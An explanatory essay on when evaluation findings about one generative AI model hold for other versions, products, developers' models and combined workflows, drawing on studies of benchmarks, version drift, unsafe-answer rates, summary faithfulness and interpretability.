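# When evaluation findings about one generative AI model hold for other models and for people who use several

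## What an evaluation tests and what readers conclude from it

To evaluate a generative AI model, researchers give it a set of tasks, record its output and judge the output by a fixed rule. Most evaluations cover one model or a few. Most readers want to know about something the researchers did not test, such as the model in their own office software, next year's release, or language models as a class. Whether a result also holds for these cases is a question of external validity, which social scientists have long studied.

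Suppose that in April a research group asks one chatbot 200 questions about employment law, and 30 of the answers cite a court ruling that does not exist. A newspaper reports the study under the headline "AI makes up court rulings". In October a personnel manager reads the article. She has never used that chatbot. She drafts letters with a second company's system and checks them with a third company's. She cannot tell from the study whether to expect 15 in every 100 of her letters to cite an invented ruling, because her use differs from the test in several ways.

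### Models, versions, products and families

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to an input called a prompt. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that change during training but not during ordinary use.

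A model version is one fixed set of weights, but a company can change the weights behind a product name without changing the name. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which may differ considerably between March and September in its abilities and in how it answers the same prompt.

Users interact with a product, which consists of a model plus a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before every conversation), often web search, a memory of earlier chats, safety filters, and an interface. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how much a product can differ from its underlying model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, Fable 5 has the same base model as another Anthropic release, Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards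 for requests that touch on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model. When a request triggers a safeguard, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic put the share of affected sessions below 5%, while the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis saw about 8% of its test tasks go to the older model. These figures need not conflict, since one counts sessions and the other counts tasks.

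Evaluators then had to decide what they were testing. Most used the model through the API, the interface for programs, where it refused to answer if a prompt triggered a safeguard. They could count the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes this as a choice between a "pure" test, which tries to isolate Fable 5's own abilities, and a "practical" test, which includes the refusals and Opus 4.8's answers. Both tests are sensible, but readers will see the results of both under the same name.

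A model family is a group of models that share a developer, base weights, training data or a teacher model (one whose output the others learned from). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are about as closely related as two named models can be. Models from rival companies can also belong to the same family if one learned from the other's output.

### What comes out of an evaluation

The simplest result is a score, such as the share of tasks a model gets right. Many of the scores reported in the news combine several tests. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine, with equal weight given to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The company introduced this version on 27 October 2026, when it dropped three of the older tests, added two and revised three more. Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 64.9 in June. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 65 in November, according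 to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Because the two scores come from different sets of tests, they don't show how much Anthropic's models improved in those five months, although a reader comparing them might conclude that there was no progress.

Other evaluations measure a rate, which is how often a behaviour occurs, such as the 30 invented rulings in 200 answers. Still others measure an effect by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. In an example Lin recounts, Takemoto had reported that GPT models facing moral dilemmas seemed to prefer saving more lives and saving humans over animals. Oh and Demberg then relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the preferences reversed. Takemoto's result held for the original wording but was too narrow to show that GPT models have human-like moral preferences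 in general.

A complete finding includes both the result and the models, settings and tasks on which the researchers obtained it. For example, "Fifteen per cent of answers cited an invented ruling" is incomplete without the model version, whether it had web search, and which 200 questions the researchers used.

A ranking of models contains several claims at once. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) separates them for BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark by Srivastava and colleagues that covered 55 language models. One can ask whether, when the subtasks change, a particular model such as GPT-3 keeps its place, the best models stay the same, the whole order holds, or the raw scores hold. Someone choosing a system to buy can tolerate changes in the lower half of the ranking, but someone budgeting for the errors that staff will have to correct needs the stronger result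 that the raw scores hold.

### External validity and the population of models

External validity is the extent to which a result holds beyond the conditions of the study. Lin writes that a result about a language model may have to hold for other prompts, tasks, model families and versions, and for human beings when researchers use the model as a stand-in for survey respondents. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) addresses the last of these. It reports that four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, reproduced a pattern known from human consumers, who are more inclined to buy a product the more useful and easy to use they find it. The paper treats this agreement as external validity. The agreement is evidence about whether findings carry over from models to people, whereas the personnel manager needs to know whether they carry over from some models to others. For her purposes, a finding carries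 over when it holds for a model, version, product or use that the researchers did not test.

Any claim that goes beyond the tested models is about a population, meaning all the models the claim covers, tested or not. Pollsters can usually define their population, such as adults living in a given country, and draw people from it at random. Evaluators rarely do either and instead choose which models to test. *Assessing Language Models for Salient Class Identification* (2026), a study of whether models can find the most important piece of code in a batch of changes, used GPT-5.4 to represent closed commercial models, DeepSeek-V3.2 for large open ones and Qwen3.5-9B for small open ones. The paper acknowledges that the three cannot represent all language models, though they do cover the common ways of running one. But with one model in each group, the study cannot show how much models within a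 group differ, and a difference between "open" and "closed" may only be a difference between DeepSeek and GPT.

The word "AI" in a headline doesn't specify which models a finding covers. It could mean the chatbots on sale that week, every language model since 2022, or models not yet released.

### Five steps from the test to the reader's conclusion

Between the April study and her own letters the manager takes up to five steps, most likely without noticing any of them.

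1. From the tested version to a later one. The developer may have replaced the weights between April and October. Some traits survive an update: Lin cites work in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable over about four months and two versions. Others do not, and the name on the screen gives no hint which is which.
2. From the model to the product. Suppose the researchers sent their questions straight to the model, while the app on the manager's screen looks rulings up on the web before it answers. Then 15% may be far too high for the app.
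3. From one developer's models to another's. Findings on GPT-4 do not automatically hold for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's LLaMA, Lin warns, because differences in design and training can produce systems that work differently under a similar surface.
4. From a few models to models in general. The newspaper took this step for its readers when it wrote "AI".
5. From single systems to work done with several. Say the drafting system really does invent a ruling in 15 letters out of 100. If the checking system catches two thirds of them, five faulty letters go out. If it accepts the same inventions, all 15 do. Separate error rates for the two systems would not tell her which.

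She does not need all five. She needs to know how two particular products behave in October and what happens when one checks the other. That is narrower than a claim about models in general, and in some ways harder to find out. A general claim is of little use to her because it could be true on average and wrong about both of her systems.

An effect found in one model may differ greatly in size in others. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, gave 1,000 Java programming tasks to four systems and counted "code smells", patterns that suggest a program will be hard to maintain. They compared the counts with those for solutions by textbook authors and professional programmers. All four systems produced more smells than the humans did, by 42% for Falcon, 62% for Gemini Pro, 64% for ChatGPT and 85% for Codex. The direction of the effect was the same for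 every system, but the excess for Codex was about twice that for Falcon.

A further result changed sign. Among Gemini Pro's programs, the incorrect ones had about 11% more smells than the correct ones. Among Falcon's they had 26% fewer. Had the researchers tested Gemini Pro alone, they could have reported that smelly code tends to be wrong code, and a team with Falcon alone could have reported the reverse, each with a statistically significant result. (Falcon, the tidiest of the four, was also the least often correct: 47% of its programs passed all tests, against 74% for Gemini Pro.)

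The title refers to "LLM-generated code" without qualification. Paul and colleagues are more careful in their discussion of validity, where they list newer models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, that appeared after they finished their experiments, and call their findings a "snapshot" of the period. Someone who reads only the title and abstract will not see that list.

### How quickly the leading models change

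This matters more because leading models are now overtaken quickly. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of language-model ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that pace, if a team tests the leading model and publishes six months later, three or four newer models will have taken the lead in the meantime.

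The pace was even faster in autumn 2026. Between 16 September and 6 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) published articles on models from seven developers: Ant Group, SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Upstage and Mistral. OpenAI replaced one of its models, GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then displaced it, as t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026) reports, and in November Fable 5.2 displaced Gemini.

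A study of one company's chatbot also leaves out at least ten other developers. Arena, a website where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, publishes weekly rankings. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the overall and web-programming lists for 23 to 29 November, which include models from eleven developers. Votes on such a site measure preference and are only a rough sign of how many people use a model day to day.

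The same lists are a reason not to dismiss older findings too quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that model's lead in February 2026. By November several newer models had passed it on that index, but Arena's voters still placed it seventh overall, one point above the newly released Fable 5.2, which is a tie given the margins of error. On the web-programming list, however, Fable 5.2 came first. How fast a tested model goes out of date therefore depends on what the reader wants from it, and a finding about Opus 4.6 from the spring may still be about a model that many people like as much as its successors.

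## Which claims can rest on a single model

Whether a study of a single model can support a claim depends on the kind of claim, and one experiment usually supports claims of several kinds. One invented ruling in the April study is enough to show that a chatbot can invent a court ruling, but no number of answers from that chatbot could show that chatbots in general do so 15% of the time. The table sorts the kinds of claims, with the employment-law study as the example.

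| Claim | Example | What one model can establish | What refutes it | What further evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A chatbot can invent a ruling | The whole claim | Proof that the case was an error, e.g. the ruling exists after all | A check of the case itself |
| Level | 15% of answers cite an invented ruling | The rate for that version, with those settings and questions | A clearly different rate on similar questions or, if the claim is about chatbots in general, in other models | Rates from many models, and the spread among them |
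| Direction | Web search reduces inventions | The effect of search on that model | A model in which search has no effect or the opposite one | The same comparison inside several unlike models |
| Ranking | Chatbot A invents fewer rulings than B | Nothing, since a ranking takes at least two | A reversed order on equally suitable questions | The same test for every model in the ranking |
| Mechanism | It invents rulings by imitating the form of real citations | How that model does it, if researchers can alter its training or internals | Removing the supposed cause while the behaviour stays | Signs of the same process in other models |
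| Universality | All chatbots invent rulings | Nothing, though one model can refute it | One chatbot that never does | A reason why no chatbot could be otherwise |

### When the claim is about a psychological trait

Existence claims are harder to support when they concern a trait such as anxiety. The output "I am anxious" proves that a model can produce that sentence, but not that the model is anxious. For such claims, Lin proposes a "dual-validity" framework that joins two traditions of research on people. Psychometrics deals with what a score means, such as whether a questionnaire measures anxiety. Causal inference deals with whether a study's design justifies a conclusion about cause and effect, and how far that conclusion extends. Lin argues that psychological studies of language models need both because researchers often treat the same output as a measurement of the trait and as the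 outcome of an experiment.

Stronger claims require more evidence. A psychologist who uses a model to sort diary entries into anxious and calm only has to show that the sorting is accurate and survives small changes to the prompt. If she says that the model itself shows an anxious pattern, she also needs evidence that its answers are consistent with each other and measure anxiety. If she uses the model as a stand-in for human respondents, its answers must also match those of a specified group of people and keep matching when she rewords the questions. The most ambitious claim, that the model helps to explain human anxiety, requires evidence about the processes inside it.

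Lin cites work in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. In other work, trivial changes to the format of a prompt, such as extra spaces, changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Testing more models does not solve this kind of problem. If twenty models endorse "I worry about the future", a psychologist still doesn't know whether any of those endorsements reflects anxiety, which in people presupposes a lasting self and a sense of time. She has to establish what the score means before it is worth checking how many models share it.

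### The missing premise

The newspaper that wrote "AI makes up court rulings" reasoned roughly like this:

1. Model M does X.
2. M is a language model.
3. Therefore language models do X.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. "Rover bites, Rover is a dog, so dogs bite" has the same form. It shows that some dogs bite, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

The argument needs a further premise, that M is typical of language models with respect to X, unless "language models do X" means only that some of them do, which M alone proves. If it means that most do, M has to resemble the majority. If it means that all do, typicality is not enough, because a typical model can coexist with exceptions, and one would have to assume that models don't differ at all in this respect. When the claim is about a rate, M's rate can equal the average and still be a poor guide to any other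 model's if the rates vary widely.

People often accept the premise for bad reasons, such as M being the most popular or most capable model. Popularity has no obvious bearing on how often a model invents rulings, and the most capable model is by definition unusual in at least one way. Researchers sometimes choose M because X was so striking in it, in which case M is more likely to be an extreme case than a typical one.

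A claim has better support if someone has measured X, or something close to it, in many models and found little variation, or if there is reason to think that whatever causes X in M also operates in the others. Three studies that compared several models show how much the first kind of support varies with the claim.

### Levels: unsafe answers from 1% to 50%

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on sensitive matters in South Asia, including caste, religion, politics and health. The team wrote 500 prompts in English, a quarter of them harmless controls, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Each model answered 6,000 prompts, for 60,000 answers in all. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Bilingual annotators also labelled 3,000 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o reasonably well (a Cohen's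 kappa of 0.64, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect).

The share of unsafe answers was 0.98% for Grok-3, 2.63% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20.70% for GPT-4o Mini, 45.50% for Mistral-7B and 49.52% for Qwen1.5-7B. A team that tested only Grok-3 could have reported, based on 6,000 answers, that unsafe answers are rare in these languages. A team that tested only Qwen could have reported, based on just as many, that about half of answers are unsafe. Collecting more answers from Grok-3 would give a more precise estimate of its own rate but not of Qwen's. All ten models received the same label on just 0.35% of the prompts, though requiring ten models to match when there are four possible labels is a strict standard.

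Testing one typical model may not be enough. Of the ten models, GPT-4o Mini had the rate closest to their average of 18.7%, yet its rate differed from each of the other nine by more than 7 percentage points.

Some of the spread comes from the choice of models, since Qwen1.5-7B and Mistral-7B are small and old compared with Grok-3. Without the two older models, the range is 1% to 34%. Results can be similar or very different among models from the same developer. Meta's three Llama models lay between 5.28% and 8.72%, but Cohere's two were at 12.93% and 33.53%.

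The judge's error rates are too low to explain a gap between 1% and 50%, but they matter for the ranking near the top. In an analysis of 400 samples, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 8.25% false negatives and 3.8% false positives, so the difference between Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 is too small to rely on. The ranking also depends on what one counts. Claude Sonnet 4 gave fewer unsafe answers than Llama 4 but also fewer safe ones, largely because it refused 27% of the time, compared with 12% for Llama 4.

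### Directions: the same sign in 22 models

The direction of a difference can be much steadier across models than the level of a score. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models summarise a document less faithfully when it contradicts what they learned in training. It used 940 pairs of documents that shared a template and differed only in the central claim, which agreed with the models' knowledge in the "confirming" version and conflicted with it in the "opposing" one. If a document says that a study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 5, a faithful summary reports that the study confirmed this, with or without a separate note that the claim is false. A summary saying that the study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 4 is unfaithful, and the reader has no way of noticing the change.

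Another model, Qwen-2.5 32B, judged the summaries. Zahraei and colleagues then calculated a gap for each model:

gap = share of faithful summaries of confirming documents − share of faithful summaries of opposing documents

A gap of zero would mean that a model reports what the document says, whether or not it conflicts with the model's training. The gap was positive in all 22 model versions tested, ranging from 3.8 percentage points in a version of Tulu-3 8B that had no safety data in its training to 32.3 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A team that tested only one of the 22 would have got the direction right for the others, but could have been wrong about the size by a factor of eight.

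A second comparison was nearly as consistent. In 20 of the 22 versions, the gap was larger for health and science misinformation and social bias (30.7 points on average) than for factual and mathematical claims (16.8 points). One exception was an early version of OLMo-3 7B, where the gaps were 5.9 and 9.7 points. A team that tested only that version would have reported the opposite pattern.

These 22 results are not fully independent, because 13 of the versions are different sizes and training stages of two model series, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, and Tulu-3 builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. Finding the effect in all 22 versions does not justify the paper's statement that it is "universal", although it makes an exception among similar models less likely.

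Claude Sonnet 4.6 also illustrates what "typical in the respect that matters" means. It was faithful on confirming documents 99.0% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On opposing documents it was faithful 66.7% of the time, compared with 78.6% for GPT-4o and 83.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Someone who had checked only the confirming documents would have thought it was typical.

### Directions that depend on the model

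In the same study, the direction of one effect varied between models. Zahraei and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by instructing 15 models to report only what the document states, without their own knowledge, opinion or judgment. On opposing documents, ten became more faithful, one did not change and four became less faithful. (The paper counts five as worse, but one of the five changed by 0.0.) GPT-4o improved by 17.5 points and Gemma-3 12B fell by 6.6.

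The new instruction lowered Gemma-3 12B's faithfulness on documents about social bias from 86.9% to 60.6%, probably because it ruled out disclaimers. The model had often restated a claim and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. A guide based on tests with GPT-4o alone would have recommended the instruction to everyone, including users of Gemma-3 12B.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, found a more thorough dependence on the model. Researchers often train a model on one data set and then test it on an "out-of-distribution" set, which was built differently. A good score on the second set suggests that the model has learned the task itself and not just quirks of the training data. Most studies use only one such set, and readers tend to assume that a model that passes would pass others too.

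To check this, Boglioni and colleagues took seven models (four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo2) and trained them further on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The training examples came from one of two standard datasets, MNLI or SNLI. At several points during training, the researchers tested each model on seven other datasets.

Scores on different sets usually rise together, simply because the model is getting better at the task. The researchers therefore predicted each out-of-distribution score from the model's score on the kind of data it was training on, and kept only the remainder, e = actual score − predicted score. Then they calculated how the remainders for two test sets move together:

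ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e(d₁), e(d₂))

A positive ρ means that when a model does better than expected on test set d₁, it also tends to do better than expected on d₂. For the same pair of test sets, ρ could be strongly positive in one model and negative in another. ρ showed no clear trend with model size or choice of training data.

After training on SNLI, the 30-billion-parameter OPT reached 76.8% accuracy on SciTail, a set drawn from science questions, but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 did better on PAWS (69.6%) than on SciTail (60.7%). Using only one of these tests would have missed one model's weakness, and the choice of test would have determined which model ranked higher.

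The models are old by the standards of 2026, and the study covers a single task. Each correlation is based on three training runs, so some of the weaker ones may have changed sign by chance. The study is still useful as a counterexample, because anyone who argues from success on one test set to success on another now has to show that the link holds for the model in question.

### When a shared cause supports the premise

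The other way to support typicality is to find out what causes X. If other models share that cause and nothing in them blocks it, we have reason to expect X in them too, even before anyone has tested them.

Zahraei and colleagues could look for such a cause because the developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 publish versions from intermediate stages of training. In one stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The faithfulness gap at least doubled at this stage in all four series they could follow. It rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points in Tulu-3 70B and from 5.0 to 11.3 in OLMo-3 7B. When they repeated the DPO stage for Tulu-3 8B with different pairs, in which the better answer was the faithful summary of an opposing document, the gap was 10.7 points instead of 21.6.

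This is stronger support for carrying the finding over than a list of models with positive gaps, because it identifies something that other models may share. As the paper acknowledges, the experiments do not separate the effect of DPO as a method from the effect of the preferences in the training data. If the method causes the gap, the finding should extend to other models trained with DPO. If the data cause it, the finding should extend to models that learned from similar preferences by any method, and a developer who uses DPO with other data may have no problem. Safety data, the most obvious candidate, accounts for little of the overall gap. When the researchers trained a model without it, the gap after DPO was 20.2 points instead of 21.8, although faithfulness on safety topics improved by 7.5 points.

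When two models share the cause of an effect, a finding about one is also a better guide to the effect's direction in the other than to its size. The same training stage roughly doubled the gap in OLMo-3 and multiplied it by more than seven in Tulu-3 70B.

### What it means for two models to have the same mechanism

Models can arrive at similar behaviour in different ways. When Zahraei and colleagues had models reason in writing before they summarised, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly argued that the document was misinformation and did not report its claim for that reason. When GPT-4o was unfaithful, it usually altered the claim without mentioning the change in its reasoning. A finding that both models are less faithful to opposing documents therefore does not explain how this happens in either model.

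Written reasoning may also be a poor record of what happens inside a model. Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the internals directly and try to identify the circuit, the set of components that produces a given behaviour. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify expecting a circuit found in GPT-2 to exist in other models, and what it would mean for another model to have the "same" circuit.

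The difficulty is a practical one. Language models consist of layers, and each layer usually contains several attention heads. An attention head determines how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two models can have the same architecture and the same training data and differ only in their seed, the number that fixes their random starting weights, and head 1 in layer 3 may still do one job in the first and another job in the second. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which circuits can match:

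- Functional: the components do the same job, wherever they are.
- Positional: they sit in the same place, either in absolute terms (layer 3) or relative to the depth of the model (halfway up).
- Developmental: they form at the same point in training, for example after the model has seen 2 billion tokens.
- Relational: they work with other components in the same way, for example always in the layer after heads of a certain type.
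- Configurational: they correspond to the same region or geometric structure in the space of the model's weights.

In Trott's view, probably only the functional match is a strict requirement. Matches on the other axes make a claim of sameness more specific and convincing. The best example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. Earlier research found induction heads in models of various sizes. They form at similar stages of training, lie at similar relative depths and work with another type of head, so they match on four of the five axes.

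Trott tested an even simpler component, the 1-back head, which directs attention to the immediately preceding token. The test used four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, of Pythia, a family of small open language models. Each size had nine versions that differed only in their seed, and Trott tested every version at 16 points in its training. At each point, Trott measured the average share of attention that a head gave to the preceding token in sentences from ten English stories.

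Strong 1-back attention appeared at about the same point in all four model sizes, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation across all the models. The correlation in development averaged 0.99 between versions that differed only in seed and reached 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, the attention heads formed slightly earlier and became stronger.

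The heads' location, however, was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and location also varied across model sizes. A researcher with only one version could have correctly reported that a 1-back head forms after about 2 billion tokens and sits in layer 3. The timing holds for the other versions, but the layer often doesn't, and the researcher could not have learned this from one version.

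Trott measured where the heads direct attention, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the study leaves the functional axis open. Trott also deliberately chose a very favourable case, a simple component in closely related models, because if correspondence failed there, it would be unlikely to hold elsewhere. There was a reason for choosing this component too, since looking at the previous token helps a model predict the next one, which is how all these models learn. That is the kind of shared cause that supports typicality, and it extends well beyond Pythia. A shared cause would be harder to find for a circuit that handles, say, citations of court rulings.

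### The case for studying one model

None of this makes single-model studies second-rate, and the case for them does not rest on convenience alone.

Many important claims are that something can happen or that a general claim is false, and one example is enough to establish either. If a company says that its safety training makes a certain kind of leak impossible, one leak disproves the claim, and there is no need to test other models.

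Another reason to study a single model is that it allows more depth. A broad survey can show that a gap exists in 22 models without showing where it comes from. Finding the source requires studying one model's internals. Zahraei and colleagues did this with Gemma-3 27B by comparing its internal activity for opposing and confirming versions of the same document. At one layer, the difference lay almost entirely along a single direction. When they removed that component, the model produced faithful summaries in 11 of 12 cases where it had previously failed. Such experiments require access to a model's weights, which the companies behind Claude and GPT-4o do not release. Researchers who want to study internals must use models whose weights they can access, and it may be better to understand one of those models properly than to have a single number for each of twenty.

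People may also care only about the one model. A hospital that uses a particular model to summarise patient records needs to know only how that model behaves. Trott concedes that the problem of generalising disappears if interpretability research aims only to describe individual models. The problem would also shrink if software could automatically find the circuits in every new model, although researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble each other and how.

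Critics can accept all of this and still object when the title of such a study refers to "language models" in general. An experiment on a model's internals shows what causes a behaviour in that model. However careful the experiment, applying its result to other models requires assuming that this one is typical, and studying a single model doesn't show how much others vary. The hospital avoids this problem only while its model stays the same.

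Choosing models by access also biases the sample. Public models exist because of particular research or commercial interests, as Trott points out, and nobody designed them to represent all possible models. Those released with several seeds and training stages tend to be small. The largest Pythia model in the test has about a thousandth as many parameters as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in IndicSafe. Models that are easy to study may therefore be unlike the models people use.

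A study can examine one model in depth and still cover others, because the intervention is usually most of the work. Checking whether a behaviour has the same direction in a few unlike models often takes little effort. Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap in 22 versions, followed it through training in four series and changed the preference data for one model. Each result is sound when stated with its own sample size, but readers go wrong when they assume the preference-data experiment also covered all 22 versions.

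## From one version to the next, and from a model to a product

The hospital that tested its own record-summarising model is making a smaller inference than someone who applies a finding about GPT to Claude, but the system its staff use may still differ from the one tested. The company behind the model may replace the weights, or keep them and change how long the model reasons before it answers. Or the researchers may have sent their questions to the API while the hospital's staff type theirs into a chat window. Findings should hold across these differences better than across larger ones, such as that between GPT and Claude, and the little available evidence suggests that they do, but researchers have documented exceptions for all three.

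### Drift behind an unchanged name

The best-known case comes from *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks, including deciding whether a number is prime. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) puts the difference in performance between versions at up to 60%. It was easy to conclude that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics.

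The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test had measured a change in behaviour and not in ability. A model that can't test for primes may still have a habit of answering "prime" or "not prime". If most of the numbers in the test are prime, the habit of answering "prime" earns a high score, and an update that reverses the habit looks like a collapse in ability. Chen and colleagues had some evidence against this objection. They read eight of the March GPT-4's step-by-step answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. But eight answers is a small sample, and in one answer about the number 19,997, the model set out the correct procedure and then stated that no smaller prime divides it, without showing the divisions.

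How much the objection matters depends on what the result is used for. A company whose software relies on the answers has to deal with a change in behaviour whatever its cause. A forecaster who wants to know whether GPT models are improving should not count this result as evidence that they got worse.

Newer studies have also found changes in behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The developer was able to point that name to an updated version, which may explain the reversal.

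Developers also offer dated versions, which should protect researchers from such changes, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a change in one of them, the GPT-4o of 6 August 2024. The study used GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents that adapt to their evaluator, and measured the "coupling" between the two. The coupling averaged 1.176 in eight runs in May 2026. In eight runs in June, with the same protocol and the same dated version, it was zero every time. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the researchers' own software might also have produced exactly zero in all eight runs if it had stopped reading the evaluator's answers correctly. The researchers checked the protocol and the version name, and they present the result as a single case.

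A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares June and August answers from one fixed set of weights. The study splits the model's tendency towards "yes" or "no" into several components. One had halved by August and another was identical, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The model had also begun to refuse two questions about veterinary matters. A setting outside the researchers' control seems to have contributed. In June the model used its reasoning mode in 59% of runs, and in the configuration that they later recovered it did so in all of them. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior" and recommends that researchers record when they collected their data as well as the model's name.

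Some changes are simply faults. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to one service, and a fault that inserted stray characters into the output. An evaluation run during such an episode measured the fault along with the model.

### How large the drift is

These are striking cases, and researchers are more likely to write up a reversal than two months without change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) is a better guide to the usual size of drift because it tracked several chatbots daily and compared their drift with the differences between them. The chatbots scored a list of presidential actions. After 25 days, scores from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus differed from the same model's earlier scores by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. On any single day, they differed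 from the other models' scores by 0.67 to 0.88 points.

A month-old result was therefore a better guide to the same chatbot than a fresh result from a competitor, but not much better, since the drift was more than half the difference between models. Some of that drift is ordinary variation, because a chatbot may also score differently when it gets the same question twice on one day. Some may come from news that the chatbots could look up. The study also concerns opinions, which have no correct answer to keep a model's responses stable, so drift on factual questions may well be smaller.

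For organisations that want to measure drift in their own system, *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic:

D = share of requests x for which g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)

Here g₁(x) is the kind of outcome the old version produces for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person, and g₂(x) is the new version's outcome. If an employer puts the same 200 legal questions to its system in April and October, and 10 get a different kind of outcome, D is 5%. A high D is not necessarily bad, since the new version may be right to decline. D can also be low when the new version's answers are worse. If both versions answer a question but only the new one invents a ruling, D counts this as no change, so *RADE* recommends scoring the content of the answers as well.

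D also needs to be compared with how often a single version gives different answers to the same question. When Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the same version a second time, its answers differed in 2.8% of cases in one comparison and 7.0% in another. If the employer's system varies about that much, a D of 5% might mean that nothing has changed. The employer can find out by asking the April version every question twice, which takes little extra work in April but may be impossible by October.

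*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign that predicts, across updates, which answers will get worse. For now, users who need to know whether an update has worsened results on their own tasks have to run those tasks again.

### What researchers can and cannot learn from closed models

Michaelov and colleagues argue that such difficulties make closed models unsuitable for most research about language models. They define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text, such as ChatGPT in a browser. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download the weights for, along with a description of its architecture and the code to run it. They see three problems with closed models.

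The *versioning problem* is that a researcher cannot be sure that today's model is the one that had the same name last month. Even when a name stays with one version, the company eventually withdraws that version. Both versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number study have been withdrawn, so nobody can repeat the test to settle the argument about it. Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model. Its output may still vary a little with the hardware and with quantization (rounding the weights to save memory), but researchers can report both.

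A chatbot's output depends on its model, on the rule for choosing among the words to which the model assigns high probability, and on the other parts of the product. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these produced a result, which is known as the *credit assignment problem*. Suppose chatbot A invents fewer court rulings than chatbot B. A may have a better model, or it may have an equally good model and a filter that checks citations. Buyers may not care which, but a researcher who attributes the result to A's training could be wrong.

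The *information restriction problem* is that closed models return only text, although many tests need the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. For example, a researcher can test whether a model's expectations fit the physical world by giving it a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and stuffs an old sweater instead, then comparing the probabilities it assigns to "leaves" and "water" as the filling. If the researcher can only ask which filling is more sensible, she tests the model's skill at answering questions, which favours large and heavily trained models.

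Michaelov and colleagues then go through the goals that a study might have:

| Goal of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Producing a solution that people can verify, e.g. a mathematical proof | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle, with a remedy for versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, with remedies for versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
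| Explaining behaviour from a model's output | Only in principle, with remedies for all three problems | Yes |
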